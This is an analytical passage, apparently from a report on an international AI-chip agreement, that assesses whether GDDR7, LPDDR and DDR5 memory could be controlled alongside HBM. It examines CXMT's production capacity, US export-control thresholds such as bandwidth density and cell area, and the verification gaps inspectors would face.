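GDDR7 looks like the easiest of these memories to add to an HBM control, because three companies make it, none of them Chinese, and it has fewer uses than LPDDR or DDR5. Nvidia's current gaming cards use GDDR7, while the PlayStation 5 and current Xbox consoles use the older GDDR6. A control on GDDR7 would not affect phones, cars or most PCs.

The strongest argument for extending controls to GDDR is that it has few direct buyers. Nvidia supplies GDDR7 together with its processors to the companies that build graphics cards, which means that much of the world's supply passes through one customer. Inspectors could compare the number of memory packages Nvidia buys with the number needed for the cards that use the processors it ships. They could then ask the memory makers about any other buyers.

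This arrangement may not last. *NVIDIA Allegedly Mulls Shipping GPUs To Partners Without GDDR7 VRAM* (Harper) relays a rumour that Nvidia might leave card companies to buy their own memory. If Nvidia did so, inspectors would have to reconcile the accounts of every card company.

Even with Nvidia as the main buyer, the accounts would have to be extremely accurate. Forty million graphics cards a year, each with 12 GB of memory in 2 GB packages, would use 240 million packages. An error of 0.1% would leave 240,000 packages unaccounted for, enough for 15,000 accelerators with 16 packages each.

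GDDR7's AI and graphics uses are also becoming harder to separate. Samsung told investors in July 2026 that it would expand shipments for both AI accelerators and graphics products, according to The Korea Herald. The 3 GB packages that suit AI cards may also appear in cheap gaming cards. TrendForce reports market rumors of an RTX 5050 with three of them.

These weaknesses are a reason to record GDDR7 sales rather than restrict them. Reporting by the three makers and their direct customers would barely affect civilian users and could reveal a large order from an unexpected buyer. It would detect few buyers who got their memory in finished graphics cards.

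The record would also leave out accelerators that use other types of memory. Intel's Crescent Island, for example, gets slightly more bandwidth from LPDDR5X than the RTX Pro 5500 does from GDDR7. A state that expected inspectors to watch GDDR7 could instead design its accelerators for LPDDR5X, which CXMT already makes in China.

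## China's own production of LPDDR and DDR5

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's only large maker of LPDDR5X and DDR5. The more of this memory it can make, the less other countries would achieve by refusing to sell theirs to China. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would have to visit CXMT's factories too.

### How CXMT began

CXMT was founded in 2016 and is based in Hefei. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces its technology to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. In 2019 CXMT licensed a large set of DRAM patents from the company that had bought Qimonda's. CXMT's managers have also claimed to hold about 2.8 TB of Qimonda's technical documents. CXMT recruited experienced engineers from Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking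 technology to it.

State investment funds in Hefei provided about 80% of the money for the first phase, or 14.4 billion of 18 billion yuan, and kept investing through nearly a decade of losses. China's government has already shown that it can build a DRAM industry against established rivals, though other governments may not be as patient.

### What CXMT makes

CXMT's first product, in 2019, was a DDR4 chip. Its draft listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), lists DDR5 dies of 16 and 24 gigabits that run at up to 8 Gb/s per pin. CXMT's LPDDR5X packages hold up to 16 GB and reach 10.667 Gb/s per pin. That speed matches the flagship phone memory of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). In September 2026 CXMT showed a next-generation LPDDR6 chip, according to IBTimes Australia's *CXMT Shares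 Slip 1.4% as China's DRAM Champion Eyes $5.2 Billion Expansion*.

These products are good enough for AI accelerators. At its top speed, a CXMT LPDDR5X package with 64 data pins delivers about 85 GB/s. Seventeen packages would give an accelerator slightly more bandwidth than Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 gets from GDDR7, and 40 would match the bandwidth of an H100. CXMT's DDR5 could also support training with offload. Its largest modules hold 96 GB, so a server with 24 slots would have 2.3 TB. Seven such servers could hold the 16 TB of data structures needed to train a trillion-parameter model.

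LPDDR accounted for 66% of CXMT's revenue in 2025 and DDR for 32%. An industry source told Yicai that more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, contain CXMT memory. CXMT's prospectus names Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent among its end customers. All three reportedly ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards for AI, but they also run ordinary servers, so a delivery of CXMT memory to one of them would not show whether the memory was for AI.

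CXMT is weaker in server memory, where customers want years of evidence that parts are reliable, but its position may be improving. A source at an AI server company in Shenzhen told Yicai that the company used to buy from Micron but had significantly increased its purchases from CXMT in 2026.

### Capacity and output

The table gives estimates by Wang and colleagues of CXMT's capacity in wafer starts per month. The figures after 2025 are forecasts.

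| End of year | All DRAM | Of which HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

By the end of 2026, CXMT would have almost as much capacity as Micron (385,000) and about half as much as Samsung (720,000). Press reports sometimes exaggerate its growth. *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (Maruccia) compares a monthly figure for 2020 with a quarterly one for 2025 in its headline. The quarterly figure equals 240,000 wafers a month, so output grew sixfold, not eighteenfold.

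CXMT also gets less memory from each wafer than its rivals do. Wang and colleagues put its 2025 share of world capacity at 13% in one place and 11% in another, but its share of bits shipped at only 9%. For 2027, they forecast 17% of capacity and 12% of bits. A CXMT wafer therefore yields roughly 70% to 80% as many bits as the world average, even though the leaders lower that average by using many of their wafers for HBM, which yields far fewer bits per wafer. Inspectors who counted wafers and assumed average bits per wafer would overestimate CXMT's output.

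CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue has grown much faster. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the prospectus, and 7.7% in the fourth, according to 王's *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026). It reached 10% by the second quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). Higher prices explain much of CXMT's recent growth. In the first quarter of 2026, its shipments rose by 11% and its average price by about 57%.

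If CXMT makes a tenth of the world's roughly 50 billion gigabytes of DRAM a year, its annual output is about 5 billion gigabytes. Equipping a million accelerators with 128 GB each would take just over nine days of that output.

### Expansion to 2030

CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035, according to Counterpoint Research. The headline of Shilov (2026), *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, is misleading because the article attributes the 30% figure to the investor Dan Niles, who was forecasting China's total share rather than CXMT's.

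Shilov also describes plans for a sixth large factory, part of the expansion to more than 600,000 wafers a month. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports talks about a second factory in Beijing. CXMT's stock market listing in July 2026 raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion), giving it money to build.

Citrini Research expects faster growth. Its forecast for 2030, reported by Tom's Hardware, gives these capacities in wafers per month:

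- CXMT: 950,000
- YMTC and its affiliate XMC: 200,000
- Swaysure: 140,000
- JHICC: 120,000

Together the Chinese companies would have a wafer capacity of 1.41 million, compared with 1.14 to 1.45 million for Samsung and 1.18 million for SK Hynix. If Micron doubled its current capacity by then, Chinese companies would have about 30% of the combined capacity of Chinese, South Korean and US makers.

China's share of memory output would be smaller than its share of wafers. If each Chinese wafer still yielded only 70% to 80% of the average number of bits, 30% of the wafers would give 21% to 24% of the memory. All of these forecasts also assume that Chinese companies can get enough tools.

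### Other Chinese makers and GDDR

YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage, is the most important new entrant. It plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and to build HBM with a local partner, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. The report's sources say YMTC began developing DRAM more than two years earlier and has finished its first designs. A treaty that required only existing DRAM makers to declare their factories would have left YMTC out, so flash makers should have to declare theirs too.

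No Chinese company appears to make GDDR in volume. CXMT lists only DDR and LPDDR products, and its prospectus describes most other mainland DRAM companies as chip designers without factories. But GDDR uses cells and production methods similar to those of DDR and LPDDR, and CXMT makes some wafers under contract for other companies. A Chinese designer could therefore ask CXMT to make a GDDR chip, though developing a competitive one would take time.

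### Foreign tools and US controls

CXMT still depends on foreign equipment. AI Frontiers reports that the company uses lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands to print circuit patterns on wafers, along with tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The American and Japanese tools include ones that deposit thin layers of material and ones that etch them away.

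Deposition and etching matter more to CXMT because it lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can't print the finest lines directly. In quadruple patterning, a factory prints coarser lines, coats their sides with a thin film and etches away the originals, which leaves twice as many lines. Repeating the process doubles the number again, so the machine only has to print a pattern about a quarter as fine as the final one. CXMT's newest process, G5, has features spaced 11.95 nanometres apart, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, SKHY Stocks In Focus*. The extra steps slow production and cause more defects.

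US controls restrict this equipment in several ways:

- **By machine:** The United States bars sales to China of the most advanced tools, including ASML's better DUV machines and some tools for the vertical connections in HBM.
- **By use:** US companies may not knowingly supply factories that make advanced DRAM, which the rules define partly by a threshold of 18 nanometres (Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*).
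- **By company:** The Entity List names companies that US suppliers need a licence to serve. CXMT was not on it as of February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, partly because Japan had lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron.

The end-use restriction is hard to enforce because many tools work for both older and newer processes. Industry sources told CSIS that several Chinese chipmakers, including YMTC, had obtained US equipment through shell companies and partner firms. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell older DUV machines to China from their home countries.

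CXMT has also stockpiled tools. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that the company probably had enough for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would have trouble expanding production or moving to newer generations of HBM.

CXMT made progress in 2026 despite the controls. In September it announced mass production of its G5 process, which it said yields at least 50% more dies per wafer than its predecessor. IBTimes Australia reported that CXMT also plans to spend 34.9 billion yuan on expansion, much of it on Chinese tools. The MATCH Act, a US bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, was still pending in August.

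### The lag in HBM and in ordinary DRAM

The controls have held CXMT back much more in HBM than in LPDDR or DDR5, as the table shows. The yields are estimates by Wang and colleagues.

| Measure | DDR5 and LPDDR5X | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's position | in mass production | HBM2 in production, HBM3 not yet stable |
| Lag behind the leaders | little or none in LPDDR5X speed | three to four years |
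| Yield | probably below the usual 85–90% | about 25% for eight-layer HBM3 |
| Share of world supply in 2025 | 9% of all DRAM bits | 1% of HBM wafers |

About 35% of HBM3 dies work, and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%. HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones and have to meet stricter requirements. Stacking can crack or warp them, and the layers have to get rid of more heat.

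CXMT does lag behind the leading manufacturers in making ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues compare its G5 process to the industry's 1a process, while the leaders have moved on to 1b and 1c. They also estimate CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make. That difference might matter to a phone company if prices fell, but it would not matter to a state that needed memory for a secret AI programme.

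The lag in HBM is partly a commercial choice, because HBM needs far more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM, which currently earns CXMT higher margins. The government could push CXMT to make more HBM anyway. Wccftech relays a Korean report that CXMT plans to devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice what Wang and colleagues expect by the end of 2026. More wafers would partly make up for low yields.

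### If China stays outside the agreement

Other countries could still deny China most of the HBM it wants. China's 2026 HBM production, as estimated by AI Frontiers, would supply only about 600,000 accelerators, while China expected up to 3.5 million domestic AI chips that year. If each of those 3.5 million chips used 128 GB of LPDDR instead, they would need 448 million GB in total, about 9% of CXMT's annual output.

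The best argument for withholding ordinary memory is that China still imports a lot of it. China accounted for more than a quarter of the world DRAM market in 2024, according to figures in CXMT's prospectus. CXMT has a tenth of world DRAM revenue, which would cover at most about 40% of China's needs. A large AI programme also needs host memory. Nvidia originally planned 768 GB per accelerator for Vera Rubin. At that rate, 3.5 million accelerators would need 2.7 billion GB, more than half of CXMT's output.

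But Nvidia has reportedly already halved that amount, and a government could give AI companies priority over phone makers. Chinese consumers would bear most of the shortage, but it would also affect buyers in other countries because China assembles many of the world's electronics.

Withholding tools would take longer to work but might have a larger effect. AI Frontiers recommends that the Netherlands stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, which would gradually reduce their output. But even if CXMT lost 90% of its ordinary DRAM production, the remaining 500 million gigabytes a year would be enough for 3.9 million accelerators with 128 GB each. Tool controls are much more useful against HBM, which China already has too little of.

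GDDR7 is a partial exception because China has no known maker of it. Withholding it could delay a Chinese company that had designed an accelerator around it, but only until the company had an accelerator design that used LPDDR5X instead.

### If China joins

The MIRI draft assumes that China would help lead the agreement, so CXMT would have to declare its factories like any other memory maker. Many of the facts about them are already public. CXMT had three factories in Hefei and Beijing when it filed its prospectus, and it is building more in Shanghai. As a listed company, it also has to publish audited accounts.

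Those records would not be a fully independent check. State funds own a large part of CXMT, and Alibaba is both a customer and a shareholder. Inspectors could compare CXMT's records with those of the outside companies it pays to package its chips, but one of these companies gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Inspectors would therefore need to take their own measurements inside the factories.

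A treaty would also have to account for the possibility that China could run a hidden production line, which would not need to be large. CXMT's estimated output in 2026 works out to about 1,350 GB per wafer. At that rate, supplying 100,000 accelerators with 128 GB each would take about 9,500 wafers, or 790 a month for a year.

Several facts suggest that China could build such a line. Chinese companies have used shell companies to buy foreign tools, and they are buying more tools from domestic suppliers, whose sales foreign governments can't easily track. Citrini estimates that CXMT can build a factory in only about 12 months, according to TweakTown's *China's CXMT is on track to nearly match Micron's DRAM production capacity*.

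Even a small DRAM line needs nearly every type of tool that a large factory has, as well as pure gases, chemicals and experienced engineers. Production takes hundreds of steps, and even with open state support, CXMT needed about three years to make its first chip. CXMT's engineers could set up a second line faster, but their absence might be noticeable. Foreign toolmakers also know where they installed many of their machines and could report any that had moved.

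A hidden line is possible, but China would have easier ways to get the memory. The 790 wafers a month are about 0.2% of CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026, so a declared factory could supply them by slightly overstating its production losses. China could also set the memory aside before the agreement took effect, which would take less than one day of CXMT's production. A hidden line would become worthwhile only if inspectors could rule out both of these options.

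China has so little capacity to make HBM that secretly moving 5,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM would have doubled CXMT's HBM capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors would therefore have a strong reason to visit CXMT even if the agreement covered only HBM, and they could collect figures on LPDDR and DDR5 during the same visits.

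## Technical thresholds that separate AI memory from consumer memory

Inspectors at a factory such as CXMT's would need to know which of its products an agreement covers. An agreement covering all DRAM would include the memory in nearly every phone and PC, so negotiators would want a technical threshold that AI memory exceeds and consumer memory does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls on technology, has already written thresholds for the memory package, the processor that uses the memory, and the factory process. A treaty could also limit how much memory each buyer or site may hold.

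### Bandwidth per square millimetre

The US rule of December 2024, published in the Federal Register (2024), controls exports of DRAM by bandwidth density:

bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack (GB/s) / its area (mm²)

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China, whether or not it meets JEDEC's HBM standard, so a maker can't avoid the control by designing its own interface. Every HBM stack in production when the control was introduced exceeded the threshold.

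BIS chose bandwidth density because buyers could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. For example, an HBM2E stack delivers about 461 GB/s, which would exceed a limit of 400 GB/s per stack. Its maker could offer a version with half the interface width and half the area that delivers about 230 GB/s, and an accelerator designer could fit twice as many in the same space. The actual rule would still cover these smaller stacks because their bandwidth density is the same.

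The table applies the formula to current memory types. The areas are approximate figures for common packages and stacks.

| Memory | Data pins | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X package | 64 | 10.667 | 85 | 174 | 0.49 |
| GDDR7 package | 32 | 28 | 112 | 168 | 0.67 |
| HBM2 stack | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 110 | 4.2 |
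| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1,178 | 121 | 9.7 |

Package sizes vary between makers, but not enough to move any of these products across the threshold. A GDDR7 package at 28 Gb/s would have to shrink to a third of its usual size to cross it.

GDDR could also exceed the threshold by getting faster. At its present size, a package would need 2 × 168 = 336 GB/s of bandwidth, or a pin speed of 336 × 8 / 32 = 84 Gb/s. The GDDR7 standard allows at most 48 Gb/s. Pin speeds in gaming cards doubled from 14 to 28 Gb/s between 2018 and 2025, and at that rate they would take about 11 more years to reach 84 Gb/s. LPDDR5X would need a pin speed of about 44 Gb/s, four times its present maximum.

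The density threshold therefore places almost no burden on civilian users, and negotiators wouldn't have to revise it soon. It also doesn't restrict accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR, because it applies to each package separately. Thirty-one GDDR7 packages would match the bandwidth of an H100, and none would need a licence. They would take up about 5,200 mm², compared with about 600 mm² for the H100's five stacks, so a designer would struggle to fit them around one processor but could spread them over several. Qualcomm's AI200 card reaches 7.4 TB/s with LPDDR packages that each have less than a quarter of the threshold density.

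The way BIS measures area also leaves a gap. For a stack inside a package, the rule divides bandwidth by the area of the package. An HBM2E stack in a package 16 millimetres square would have a density of only 1.8, below the threshold, as would an HBM3E stack in a package about 25 millimetres square. The buyer would then have to remove the stack, as buyers in China reportedly did with stacks that Taiwanese companies had attached to simple processors. A treaty could close this gap by using the area of the stack. It would also need a rule for dies sold without packages, since a GDDR7 die smaller than 56 mm² would exceed the threshold at 28 Gb/s.

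The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies from the United States and certain allied countries to ship HBM stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre to packaging plants in China without a licence, subject to strict accounting. Based on the figures in the table, HBM2 at 2 Gb/s qualifies but HBM2E does not.

### Total bandwidth at the processor

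A threshold on total DRAM bandwidth covers all the DRAM attached to one processor, so it can catch a design that combines many ordinary packages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between a processor and its DRAM chips, and explicitly includes GDDR. Memory that the processor reaches over an external connection also counts, unless the rule already counts that connection as interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't hide bandwidth by moving DRAM to a CXL device.

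Under the rule, BIS uses this measure to decide how strictly to review exports to China. Accelerators below 6,500 GB/s with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application individually instead of presuming that it will refuse. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840.

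BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of accelerators that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the limits are just high enough to include it. The limits depend on which products the US government was willing to let companies sell, so there would be no reason to copy them in a treaty with a different purpose.

A much lower limit of about 1,400 GB/s reportedly applied to China in 2025. BIS does not appear to have published it as a general rule. The next table compares both limits with consumer devices, servers and accelerators.

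| Device | Memory | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Over 1,400? | Over 6,500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC with two modules | DDR5 | 102 | no | no |
| PlayStation 5 | GDDR6 | 448 | no | no |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 gaming card | GDDR7 | 448 | no | no |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | LPDDR4X | 550 | no | no |
| Server CPU with twelve modules | DDR5 | 614 | no | no |
| Apple Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | LPDDR5 | 819 | no | no |
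| Nvidia RTX 5080 gaming card | GDDR7 | 960 | no | no |
| Nvidia Vera CPU | LPDDR5X | 1,200 | no | no |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | GDDR7 | 1,398 | no | no |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 1,500 | yes | no |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | GDDR7 | 1,792 | yes | no |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 3,400 | yes | no |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 4,800 | yes | no |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 20,500 | yes | yes |

The lower limit separates consumer products from AI accelerators fairly well. Nvidia's top gaming card is the only consumer device in the table that exceeds it, and Crescent Island exceeds it without using HBM. The higher limit affects no consumer device but leaves out even the H200.

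Lowering the limit further would not cleanly separate AI memory from consumer memory. To include the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, negotiators would have to set the limit at about 500 GB/s, which would also cover ordinary server CPUs, the Mac Studio and the RTX 5080. People use the Mac Studio for video editing, but with up to 512 GB of memory it can also run large language models, and its bandwidth alone doesn't show which use a buyer intends.

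A per-processor threshold is also easy to avoid by using several smaller processors. The AI200 card's total bandwidth of 7.4 TB/s is above the higher limit, but if the card had four processors, each would have only 1,850 GB/s. A treaty that used total DRAM bandwidth should therefore add up the bandwidth of all the processors on a card, or preferably in a server.

Total DRAM bandwidth is easy to check. An inspector who opens a server can count the packages and read their part numbers, which indicate each package's width and rated speed. The US rule relies on independent laboratories, which test a sample from each shipment and confirm the TPP, the total DRAM bandwidth and the capacity of any memory packaged with the processor. The laboratories must be based in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. Parties to a treaty would need laboratories that both sides trust.

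### Products designed to stay below a limit

When a limit affects a large market, chip companies design products that fall just below it. The US limits introduced in 2023 covered only computing performance. To comply, Nvidia cut the computing speed of its H20 chip to about 15% of an H100's but gave it 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. The H20 was still very good at generating text, which depends mainly on bandwidth. The United States restricted the H20 in 2025, when it began to limit memory bandwidth as well.

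Nvidia then designed for the new limit. The RTX Pro 5500 has a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the limit of 1,400 GB/s. Its 84 GB of memory would fit in 28 packages of 3 GB, two on each of 14 memory channels. At the usual 28 Gb/s per pin, each channel would deliver 112 GB/s, for a total of 1,568 GB/s, so Nvidia appears to have slowed the memory to about 25 Gb/s per pin to stay below the limit. The RTX Pro 6000, which has 16 channels at full speed, has only 28% more bandwidth.

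The limit also affected gaming cards. The RTX 5090 D V2, a Chinese-market version of Nvidia's top gaming card, has 24 GB of memory and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth, compared with 32 GB and 1,792 GB/s on the standard RTX 5090. Chinese gamers got a quarter less memory because the limit applied whether a card's buyer was a gamer or an AI developer.

A small cut in bandwidth slows each card but doesn't prevent a buyer from using more of them. Together, five RTX Pro 5500s exceed the 6,500 GB/s limit for a single chip, although the links between them are slow. A skilled buyer might also be able to reverse the cut if software sets the memory speed and the packages can run at 28 Gb/s. Inspectors should therefore calculate bandwidth from the packages' rated speed and the full width of the processor's memory interface, unless the maker can show that it has permanently disabled part of the interface.

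### What the rule of November 2026 changed

BIS tightened its controls again on 19 November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from using restricted accelerators in data centers abroad. Neither the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a change to any memory threshold. Both report that the new data-center control excludes HBM sold separately from a processor, which makes sense because a memory stack can't run a model on its own.

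The November rule affects an earlier provision that treats chips without HBM more leniently. In a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) presumes that any advanced logic chip is a data-center accelerator. The factory or an approved packaging company can overcome this presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the chip has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

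An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this higher limit leaves out the largest accelerators. But a designer could build an LPDDR accelerator with 34 billion transistors and put several on one card. According to the National Law Review, the November rule closes this route for designers based in China and several other countries. These designers must now generally obtain approved or authorised status.

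A treaty should not treat the absence of HBM as evidence that a chip is harmless. As more accelerators use GDDR and LPDDR, an allowance for chips without HBM would reward the designs that inspectors are least able to detect.

### The factory process

The US restricts supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM, which BIS defined in 2022 as DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. Under this definition, a factory could pack in more memory by stacking dies or using a more compact cell without changing the half-pitch. The definition also failed to cover HBM.

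In December 2024 BIS replaced half-pitch with two measures. A factory's DRAM was now advanced if its cell area was below 0.0019 square micrometres or its density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. These figures came from an industry roadmap's description of an 18-nanometre process. They are easy to reconstruct, because a modern DRAM cell usually takes up six times the square of the half-pitch:

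6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres ≈ 0.0019 square micrometres

Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the cell area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. By the same formula, the new cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of about 20.8 nanometres. BIS made the changes because it had found that DRAM sold as 18-nanometre had larger cells than the roadmap described, so the original limits missed some of the factories it meant to control. Companies' names for their processes are only loosely related to physical dimensions, so a treaty should set such figures from measurements of real chips.

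BIS also corrected a unit mismatch. The December text gave the density limit in gigabits, but its note on how companies should calculate density used gigabytes, which are eight times as large.

These limits decide which factories US companies may supply and do not restrict sales of finished memory. If a treaty used them to define AI memory, they would cover most phones. The US rule divides the capacity of the whole package, including all its stacked dies, by the package's area. An 8 GB LPDDR5X package holds 64 gigabits in about 174 mm²:

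64 / 174 ≈ 0.37 gigabits per square millimetre

This exceeds both the current and old limits. Under the current limit, a package of this size counts as advanced if it has more than about 4.3 GB, half the memory of an average phone.

Some AI memory falls below the density limit. A 3 GB GDDR7 package, the size that suits AI cards, holds 24 gigabits in about 168 mm², a density of 0.14 gigabits per mm². The cell area limit would probably still cover it, since the big makers build GDDR7 on recent processes.

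Density does not separate HBM from LPDDR either. A 36 GB HBM3E stack holds about 2.4 gigabits per square millimetre. Micron's largest SOCAMM2 module has four 64 GB LPDDR packages on a 14 × 90 mm board (1,260 mm²). If the packages covered the whole board, they would hold 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre. They must cover less than that, so their actual density is higher.

A limit on cell area could instead exempt older factories from inspection, including some of the lines that make DDR3 for cars and household devices. A process with a half-pitch of 25 nanometres has a cell area of about 0.0038 square micrometres, well above the limit. Memory from such a factory could still hold model data for training with offload, but a state would need many more chips.

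The revised definition also includes any DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, and this criterion is much better at identifying HBM. Samsung said in 2016 that its HBM2 die had more than 5,000 vias, over 36 times as many as a DDR4 die designed for stacking. The DDR4 die would therefore have had about 140. If DDR5 is similar, inspectors could distinguish HBM from the dies in Micron's 512 GB server modules by counting the vias per die, even though both require equipment that makes vias. They would need only a sample of dies and a microscope. But GDDR7 and phone memory have few vias or none, so this criterion would not extend controls beyond HBM.

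### Quantity per buyer or site

Since many consumer devices contain the same memory as AI hardware, a treaty could instead limit quantity. The November 2026 rule does this for computing power by requiring a licence for any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, whether at one site or across several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. The MIRI draft's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 250,000 TPP, which is roughly 47 times lower.

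An equally strict memory limit would be very hard to apply. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of HBM, while a single server with 24 ordinary 64 GB modules has 1.5 TB of DDR5, so a limit on total memory capacity would apply to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

A threshold on total bandwidth works somewhat better but still covers too much ordinary hardware. Sixteen H100s have a combined bandwidth of about 54 TB/s. About 44 ordinary dual-CPU servers together reach the same total, and so does an internet café with around 120 gaming PCs that have RTX 5060 cards.

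Negotiators could exempt these users by counting only processors with more than, say, 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth each. A site would then have to declare itself if it had at least 39 RTX Pro 5500s or 31 RTX 5090s. Few gamers or small businesses would have that many, though a film studio or university might. A state could avoid the rule by using cards below 1,300 GB/s, but it would need more of them, and the MIRI draft's limit on computing would still apply.

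For declared sites, the draft's computing limit already covers nearly everything this memory limit would. The memory limit's main advantage is to give inspectors a second way to check a declaration. An operator might understate a chip's computing speed or use software to reduce it during a test, but would find it harder to hide the memory packages on a circuit board.

Purchase limits have a similar problem. An RTX Pro 6000 has about half the computing speed of an H100, so 32 of them would reach the draft's limit. Each has 96 GB of memory in 32 packages of 3 GB, for a total of 1,024 packages. A shop that sells 256 RTX 5060s, with four packages each, handles the same number. If the parties set the purchase limit high enough to exempt small shops and assemblers, a secret buyer could stay below it by using a few front companies.

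The US exception for slower HBM shows how strict accounting can be when there are few buyers. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, not through a distributor, and the seller must ship them straight to the packaging plant. A plant owned by a company from the United States or certain other approved countries confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks inside them. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before making further deliveries, or report it to BIS within 60 days.

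A seller that shipped a million stacks could be missing 10,000 without exceeding the 1% limit, which is enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. A treaty could use the same accounting for HBM with a smaller tolerance. It would work less well for GDDR7, because finished gaming cards aren't sent back to be counted.

### Memory that crosses the usual categories

New types of memory will make some of these thresholds harder to apply. One is SPHBM4 (standard package HBM4), a version of HBM that JEDEC announced in December 2025. It uses the same stacked DRAM dies as HBM4 but a different chip at the bottom of the stack, with 512 data pins instead of 2,048. Each pin runs four times as fast, so the total bandwidth stays the same. With fewer wires to connect, a packaging company can mount the stack on an ordinary organic substrate without a silicon interposer.

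The density threshold would still cover SPHBM4. At HBM4's standard speed of 8 Gb/s per pin, a stack delivers 2,048 GB/s, so its package would have to be larger than 1,024 mm² (32 mm by 32 mm) to fall below 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The new bottom chip does not change this because, according to the Federal Register, the control includes HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface and contains a PHY, the circuit that exchanges signals with the processor. The dies also still need thousands of vias, so inspectors could identify them at the memory factory.

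SPHBM4 would weaken the check at the packaging plant. If many more companies could join HBM to a processor, inspectors would have to track stacks to many more sites or rely more on memory makers' records.

Memory with built-in processing is harder to classify by bandwidth density because its internal bandwidth can far exceed its external bandwidth. In 2022 SK Hynix presented a GDDR6 chip with small arithmetic units beside its memory banks, which together perform about one trillion 16-bit operations per second. When generating text for a single user, the units would read one byte per operation, or about 1 TB/s at full speed, from the chip's own memory. The chip's external connection carries only 64 GB/s. In a standard GDDR package of about 168 mm², the chip's density would be 0.38 GB/s per mm² by external bandwidth and about 6 GB/s per mm² by internal bandwidth.

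The US definitions don't clearly address this. Total DRAM bandwidth covers traffic between a processor and DRAM chips, but here the data never leave the DRAM chip. A limit on computing performance would also have little effect, because the chip has a TPP of only 16 at 16 bits, and matching the TPP of one H100 would take almost 1,000 of them. Yet 80 of these 1 GB chips would hold as much data as an H100 and read it more than 20 times as fast. They would suit text generation for a few users but would be poor at training, which needs far more arithmetic.

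For a treaty concerned mainly with training, such chips are a minor problem today. They would matter more if makers added processing to ordinary phone memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix have worked on a standard for this in LPDDR6. A simple solution would be to count the internal bandwidth of any memory chip that does its own arithmetic.

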